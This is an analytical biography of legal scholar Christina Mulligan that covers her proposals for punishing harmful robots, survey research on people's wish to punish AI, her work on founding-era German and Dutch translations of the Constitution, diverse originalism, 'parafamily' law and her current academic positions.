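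Mulligan's dilemma leaves out beings that can suffer but are not to blame. A baby can suffer, unlike a rock, but is not blameworthy in the way an adult can be, and its innocence is a reason not to punish it. The same is true of the animals to which Mulligan compares robots. Her dilemma therefore depends on her assumption that robots feel neither pain nor shame. She limits the essay to existing and near-future machines and sets aside any that might count as persons with rights, such as the android Data in *Star Trek*. Within those limits, the dilemma answers the objection about blame, but the reason for revenge still has to come from the benefit to the victim.

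### Forfeiture, repair and surrender

Mulligan considers several remedies. The state could take the robot from its owner, as some laws allow officials to destroy a vicious dog. The owner could instead keep the robot and pay its value, much as owners later did with English deodands, objects that the Crown could claim because they had caused a death. If losing the robot would burden the owner too heavily, someone could examine its code and change the program, or erase some or all of its memory and make it relearn how to behave. The remedy she thinks most satisfying is "noxal surrender", an early medieval practice of giving the animal or object that did the damage directly to the victim or the victim's family. The victim could then use the robot or smash it.

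The first two remedies fall on an owner who may have done nothing wrong. Mulligan recognizes this problem from civil asset forfeiture, in which the state takes property connected with a crime even from innocent owners, and she cites the Institute for Justice among its critics. She replies that a car is only a tool of the person who misuses it, whereas an autonomous robot is itself the agent. That distinction affects who caused the harm, but the owner still bears the loss. She adds that the threat of forfeiture would encourage owners to train their robots carefully and buy insurance. Yet in discussing civil forfeiture, she finds little evidence that making owners more vigilant outweighs the harm done to them. She would need to explain why the threat should work better for robots, especially since she admits that owners cannot fully control what their robots learn.

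Changing the robot's behavior avoids most of this cost. It may also satisfy victims better than she suggests, because victims in Fischer's research were more satisfied when they saw a change in the offender. It is unclear whether people would regard new code as a moral change. Lemley and Casey warn in *Remedies for Robots* (2019) that even ordering a robot to stop doing something will often be difficult.

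These remedies are all easiest to picture for a machine with one body. Ungless and colleagues point out that most people are more likely to meet AI as software, and they ask who "the accused" would be when a system is distributed or exists in several versions. Suppose a chatbot gives someone dangerous medical advice. If the company hands the victim a copy of the model, it can keep running the others. The transfer would be nonexclusive, in the terms Mulligan later developed with James Grimmelmann, whereas noxal surrender requires the owner to give the thing up. Deleting every copy would be a real loss to the company but would also take the service away from every other user. Deleting only the copy that answered the victim would cost the company little and be nearly meaningless if an identical one answered the next question.

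This problem does not arise with the gardening robot, because it learned to break windows from its own experiences. Destroying it or erasing its memory removes something the other robots do not have, unless someone kept a backup. A chatbot with a separate memory for each user would be an intermediate case, since a court could order the company to erase that memory and leave the shared model alone. But the victim might see this as routine maintenance. Ungless and colleagues doubt the public would accept even full deletion as punishment, because research on robots suggests that people do not regard switching one off as harmful in itself.

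### The public wish to punish machines

Mulligan had little direct evidence that people want to punish machines. Lima, Cha and colleagues supplied some in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2021). Their main study surveyed 3,315 Americans, and a smaller one repeated it with a demographically representative sample of 244. Each participant in the main study read about harm caused in medicine or war by a human, a robot or an AI program, acting either alone or under human supervision.

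On a scale from 0 to 3, participants' wish to punish averaged 1.42 for machines and 2.41 for humans. They thought the machines were only slightly aware of what they had done. They doubted that punishment would deter machines or serve as retribution, but thought machines could learn from their mistakes. Most opposed letting machines own assets, which they would need to pay damages, or giving them the physical independence that the authors consider necessary for criminal punishment.

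The authors suggest that people may want to punish machines because they hope to reform them. Their data give this little support, since participants who believed that machines could reform were no more inclined to punish them. Mulligan's account offers another explanation, that people punish machines for the sake of the victim. The survey did not test this, because participants read about other people's injuries and the authors did not ask them whether punishing the machine would make a victim feel better.

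Ungless and colleagues describe an older experiment in which a computer program divided a shared fund unfairly. Participants gave up some of their own reward so that the computer would receive less, although they later recognized that money meant nothing to it. This shows an impulse to retaliate, but not that retaliation helps. In recent experiments, people also tried to punish machines that had done wrong, but this did not consistently restore their sense of justice the way punishing humans did. That is probably the most direct evidence against Mulligan's proposal, which depends on revenge helping the people who take it.

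Ungless and colleagues worry about a "satisfaction gap", in which victims and the public remain dissatisfied whether the law punishes the machine or a human in its place. They agree with Mulligan that emotional relief for victims matters, even if punishment achieves nothing else. But they leave open what would provide that relief, and call for experiments to find out.

### The company behind the machine

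Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant objected in 2017 to making machines legal persons. They feared that companies would shift responsibility onto machines whose punishment would accomplish nothing. This objection is weaker against Mulligan's proposal than it first appears, because she does not ask for robots to become legal persons and would let courts make a manufacturer or insurer pay even if neither was the proximate cause. But a manufacturer could still quote her account of the gardening robot in its defense. Lima and colleagues cite Henrik Sætra's contrary view that people who choose to deploy systems they neither understand nor control are responsible for the results.

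Experiments give limited support to the fear that blaming machines protects companies. Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, gave 122 students a story about "Dr. A.I.", a program whose advice put several people in the hospital and killed one. One version described the program as acting for itself, and the other described it as the company's tool. In the study's statistical model, the first version lowered the responsibility assigned to the company, but the raw averages did not show this. The company scored about 72 out of 100 when the program was described as an agent and 69 when it was described as a tool, while the program scored 50 and 49. Lima and colleagues likewise found that participants held manufacturers and others responsible alongside the machine. People can evidently blame both, but a company's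 choice of words may still affect how much blame it receives.

According to Ungless and colleagues, Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch accept that punishing AI could express condemnation and discourage developers from building similar products. But Abbott and Sarch think the drawbacks outweigh these benefits, and would instead have the law designate a "responsible person" to answer for crimes an AI commits. Victims would then have a human defendant who can understand the accusation, and Gollwitzer's experiments suggest that this understanding is important. Ungless and colleagues draw on Mulligan's essay to reply that victims cannot simply choose to get satisfaction from punishing someone other than the apparent cause of their suffering.

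Mulligan's point is strongest when the designated person had no real part in the harm, since punishing a stand-in may feel as empty as a payment from the charity in her first example. It is weaker when that person is the owner or the head of the company, because participants in the 2025 experiments held owners and companies more responsible than the machines. Victims might therefore find a human defendant more satisfying than she supposes.

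In June 2025, Mulligan returned to the subject in a talk at Trinity College Dublin. She does not appear to have published the text.

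## Constitutional interpretation, family law and present position, 2016 to 2026

Around 2011, while Mulligan was writing about copyright and software patents at Yale, a friend told her that a German translation of the United States Constitution had appeared in 1787. According to Georgetown Law's *How Former Visiting Scholar Christina Mulligan Is Looking to the Past*, she asked historians and librarians about it for about a year before Michael Widener, Yale Law School's rare book librarian, found it and a Dutch translation in a German reference work that the law library already owned. The find drew her into constitutional law.

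### The Constitution in German and Dutch

When Pennsylvania began to consider the Constitution in September 1787, about a third of its people mainly spoke German. The state assembly ordered 1,500 copies in German to go with 3,000 in English, as Mulligan, Douma and colleagues (2016) recount in *Founding-Era Translations of the U.S. Constitution*. The German translator is unknown. The Dutch version came out in New York in 1788, at the request of a committee campaigning for ratification. Its translator was Lambertus De Ronde, a Dutch-born minister. Mulligan wrote the paper with Michael Douma, who handled the Dutch, Hans Lind, who handled the German, and Brian Quinn.

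Two writers on Dutch influence in America credit De Ronde with winning New York for the Constitution, but neither cites evidence from the time. Opponents of ratification won 46 of the 65 seats at the state convention. The article gives more weight to the news, received during the convention, that New Hampshire and Virginia had ratified.

The translations matter to originalists, who read a constitution by the meaning it had at its adoption. Most of them look for what the words meant to the public rather than what the drafters privately intended. The translators were part of that public and had to decide what the words meant. The article borrows an example from the linguist Roman Jakobson. Arabic has one form for two of something and another for three or more, so anyone translating "She has brothers" must either decide whether she has two or more than two, or rephrase the sentence. Translators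 also had to deal with every clause, while the pamphlets and speeches of the period covered only some of them. Dictionaries list a word's possible meanings but do not show which one it has in the Constitution.

One of the article's examples is the clause that lets Congress regulate commerce with foreign nations, among the states and with Indian tribes. Randy Barnett, who taught Mulligan constitutional law at Georgetown, argues that "commerce" meant trade in goods, including their transport. Jack Balkin of Yale argues that it covered social as well as economic dealings. The dispute matters because Congress has relied on this power for laws on subjects from marijuana to health insurance.

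The German translator had several words for "commerce" and chose *Handelschaft*, which covered the whole business of a merchant and possibly shipping. *Kaufmannschaft*, in its strict sense, meant the exchange of goods for money, while *Commerz* could mean any dealings between people. Mulligan and her co-authors place *Handelschaft* between Barnett's reading and Balkin's. De Ronde's Dutch word, *koopmanschap*, was narrower, but he had fewer alternatives.

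This is weak evidence against Balkin. Few people used *Commerz* at the time, and the translator may have avoided it for that reason alone. *Handelschaft* was already out of date by then, so the choice may reflect the translator's age or schooling more than the Constitution's meaning.

The two translators also differed over "regulate". De Ronde used *reguleeren*, to subject something to rules, while the German text has *einrichten*, which can mean setting up something new. In 2012 five Supreme Court justices concluded that the commerce power did not let Congress make people buy health insurance, although the requirement survived as a tax. The authors suggest that the German wording might have supported a different conclusion about the commerce power.

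Another clause, in Mulligan's original field, lets Congress grant patents and copyrights "for limited Times". In *Eldred v. Ashcroft* (2003), the Supreme Court allowed Congress to add twenty years to copyrights because the longer term was still finite. Both translators wrote something closer to "for a certain time", which could mean a fixed term that Congress may not extend later. The authors concede that an extended term is also a certain time.

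De Ronde admitted in print that he did not write English easily. Some sentences in the German translation are so tangled that readers need the context to understand them. Agreement between the two translations should therefore count for more than either alone, and the authors compare this to reading several language versions of a European law together. But De Ronde's printer also issued the German text in 1788, so De Ronde may have been able to consult it.

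Balkin wrote on his blog Balkinization (2015) that calling the article "theoretical dynamite" was only a slight exaggeration. If German and English speakers understood the Constitution differently, originalists have to say whose understanding was the public one. On March 3, 2025, Mulligan posted on Bluesky that the *New York Times* had cited the article. The story was about President Trump's order making English the country's official language.

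### Whose understanding counts

In "Diverse Originalism" (2018), Mulligan wrote about the people who had little or no say in adopting the Constitution. People of color and white women were largely absent from its drafting and ratification, and today's self-described originalists are overwhelmingly white men. According to Legal History Blog's *Mulligan on Diverse Originalism* (2018), her proposals include correcting for present-day interpreters' biases and reading historical sources by people of color.

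Her argument, restated in *Diverse Originalism, History & Tradition* (Mulligan, 2024), is partly about accuracy. If the Constitution means what the public took it to mean, an interpreter who reads only the writings of elite white men assumes that everyone else agreed with them. Interpreters also tend to project their own concerns onto the past, so she expects a more varied group of originalists to catch more of one another's mistakes.

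When a police officer killed Philando Castile, a Black man who had told the officer he was carrying a gun, few gun rights advocates protested. Mulligan also argues that such silences make people doubt that originalists care about their rights.

The 2024 essay applies the argument to *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen* (2022), in which the Supreme Court struck down a New York law that required people to show "proper cause" before carrying a handgun in public. The Court held that when the Second Amendment's text covers what someone is doing, the government must show that its restriction fits the country's historical tradition of regulating firearms. In practice, this means finding a similar old law. Mulligan objects that old laws record only the views of the men who had the power to pass them. A legislature may also never pass a law that everyone considers constitutional, perhaps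 because it has more urgent business.

She takes an example from the legal scholar Michael McConnell. Between 1870 and 1875, Congress debated a civil rights bill that would have desegregated public schools. Majorities in both houses supported this, which implies that they thought the Fourteenth Amendment required it or at least allowed it. But House procedure required a two-thirds vote, and the bill failed in June 1874. It would have carried if two members had switched their votes. The act that passed in 1875 left schools out, so someone who read only enacted laws would miss what most of Congress believed. The example is good evidence for looking at failed bills, but weaker evidence for the value of sources from people without power, since McConnell's evidence comes from members of Congress.

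The Court may have had a reason to favor laws over other evidence. Its opinion mentions "liquidation", the idea that a regular course of government practice can settle the meaning of an unclear text. Mulligan answers that judges should first look for the meaning in all the available evidence and turn to practice only if that fails.

At least one lower court had already reached the kind of result she feared. In *United States v. Perez-Gallan* (2022), a federal judge in Texas applied *Bruen* and held that the government could not disarm a man under a court order for partner violence. The judge reasoned that such violence existed before the founding and that the law had largely ignored it. But lawmakers may have ignored it because of their views on women, regardless of their views on guns. In *United States v. Rahimi* (2024), the Supreme Court upheld the same federal ban and said that a modern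 law need only fit the principles behind the old ones. Because the Court still drew those principles from past laws, its ruling addresses only part of Mulligan's objection.

In *Counterpublic Originalism and the Exclusionary Critique*, Fox (2016) had already argued that originalists cannot repair the exclusion of women and minorities while they assume that the text had a single public meaning. Excluded groups held their own discussions and could reach their own conclusions. If Black political conventions understood the Fourteenth Amendment more broadly than the legislatures that ratified it, for example, adding the conventions' records to the evidence would reveal the disagreement without settling it. Adopting the most common reading would leave minorities outvoted again. Fallon (2021) argues more broadly, in *The Chimerical Concept of Original Public Meaning*, that constitutional provisions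 rarely had one determinate public meaning.

The translations article accepts that a clause can have several original public meanings, and Mulligan told Georgetown Law that these are usually similar and overlapping. More sources make a shared meaning more certain, but when meanings conflict, a judge needs some other reason to choose between them. Many people value originalism because it is supposed to spare judges that choice.

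Reading excluded people's words also cannot change the fact that they had no vote. Michael Rappaport, an originalist who heard Mulligan present the paper at a conference, addressed this problem in *Originalism, Minorities, and Women*, published in Law & Liberty. He and John McGinnis argue that the original Constitution was seriously defective and did not obligate enslaved people, but that the amendments adopted after the Civil War largely corrected it. Their argument addresses the exclusion of women less well, because most women could not vote when the states ratified those amendments.

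Rappaport also rejected the suggestion that white male originalists are biased, noting that he considers Justice Clarence Thomas, a Black man, the leading originalist. Thomas later wrote the *Bruen* opinion. Mulligan finds this striking because the *Bruen* test sets aside the extensive record of how Black Americans understood the Fourteenth Amendment. His authorship also suggests that a more diverse group of interpreters will not necessarily use more varied sources.

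### Families beyond marriage

Mulligan wrote *Parafamily* (Chen and Mulligan, 2025) with Alexander Chen, the founding director of Harvard Law School's LGBTQ+ Advocacy Clinic. They argue that American law assumes too readily that people's most important relationships are within the nuclear family. A person's "parafamily" is everyone with whom they have a close and committed connection, including friends, neighbors and polyamorous partners. A single mother might want a neighbor to become her child's guardian if she is incapacitated, and a sibling to own a home with her and make her medical decisions. Legal recognition would depend on how close two people are and in what way, instead of on whether they are related by blood, marriage or adoption. The proposed reforms include domestic partnerships, legal recognition for "beneficial persons" and "semi-parents", and changes to zoning, benefits,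 adultery and discrimination laws. Marriage and parenthood would keep their present recognition. People could register some relationships in advance, and courts could recognize others afterward, though hospitals and employers would be less certain who holds which role when a relationship isn't registered. The article is in volume 105 of the *Boston University Law Review*, although Mulligan's curriculum vitae lists it under volume 103.

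### The police power and formalism

Mulligan's current project concerns the police power, the states' general power to regulate for public health, safety and welfare. Her Brooklyn Law School curriculum vitae lists talks on the subject but no publications. She presented "The Police Power and the General Law" at Georgetown in November 2025 and at a University of Texas workshop in Utah in May 2026. A week after the workshop, she joined a panel on the police power at Georgetown.

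Texas Law announced, then canceled, a talk by Mulligan titled *The Police Power and the General Law*, on the "nature, evolution, and internal limits" of the police power. "General law" usually refers to unwritten principles that courts treated as common to the states rather than made by any one of them. An internal limit would presumably come from the nature of the power itself rather than from a constitutional right. In her essay on *Bruen*, Mulligan had used the historian Jud Campbell's account of natural rights in the founding era, in which governments could restrict such rights only for the public good and with the consent of the people or their representatives. She has not published her own conclusions about the limits of the police power.

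Brooklyn Law School describes Christina Mulligan's approach to constitutional and property law as "new formalist" on her faculty page. Formalists give weight to legal categories and rules themselves, as well as to the policy results of each case. For example, she thinks the Court probably reached the right originalist result in *Bruen*, but she objects to its method.

The school does not explain what is new about her formalism. It may be that she defends legal categories by their practical benefits, such as sparing buyers from having to investigate unfamiliar property rights. "Parafamily" is less clearly formalist, because it would make the closeness of a relationship matter more than its legal category.

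### Present position

Mulligan became a Dean's Research Scholar on July 1, 2026. The three-year title recognizes scholarly work, according to Brooklyn Law School's *Six Faculty Members Honored with New Titles* (2026). The Jack Miller Center's *Bellarmine Constitution Symposium 2021* (2021) lists her as vice dean, a post she left in 2022.

In May 2026 she completed an executive master's degree in public administration at New York University's Wagner Graduate School of Public Service. She was a visiting scholar at Georgetown's Center for the Constitution in the fall of 2025. Her non-resident fellowship at the University of Texas's Bech-Loughlin First Amendment Center was for 2025–2026. Texas Law's *Christina Mulligan* lists her as a fellow, but neither she nor the university appears to have announced a renewal. She has been an affiliated fellow of Yale's Information Society Project since 2013.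 She teaches constitutional law, internet law, intellectual property, and trusts and estates at Brooklyn.
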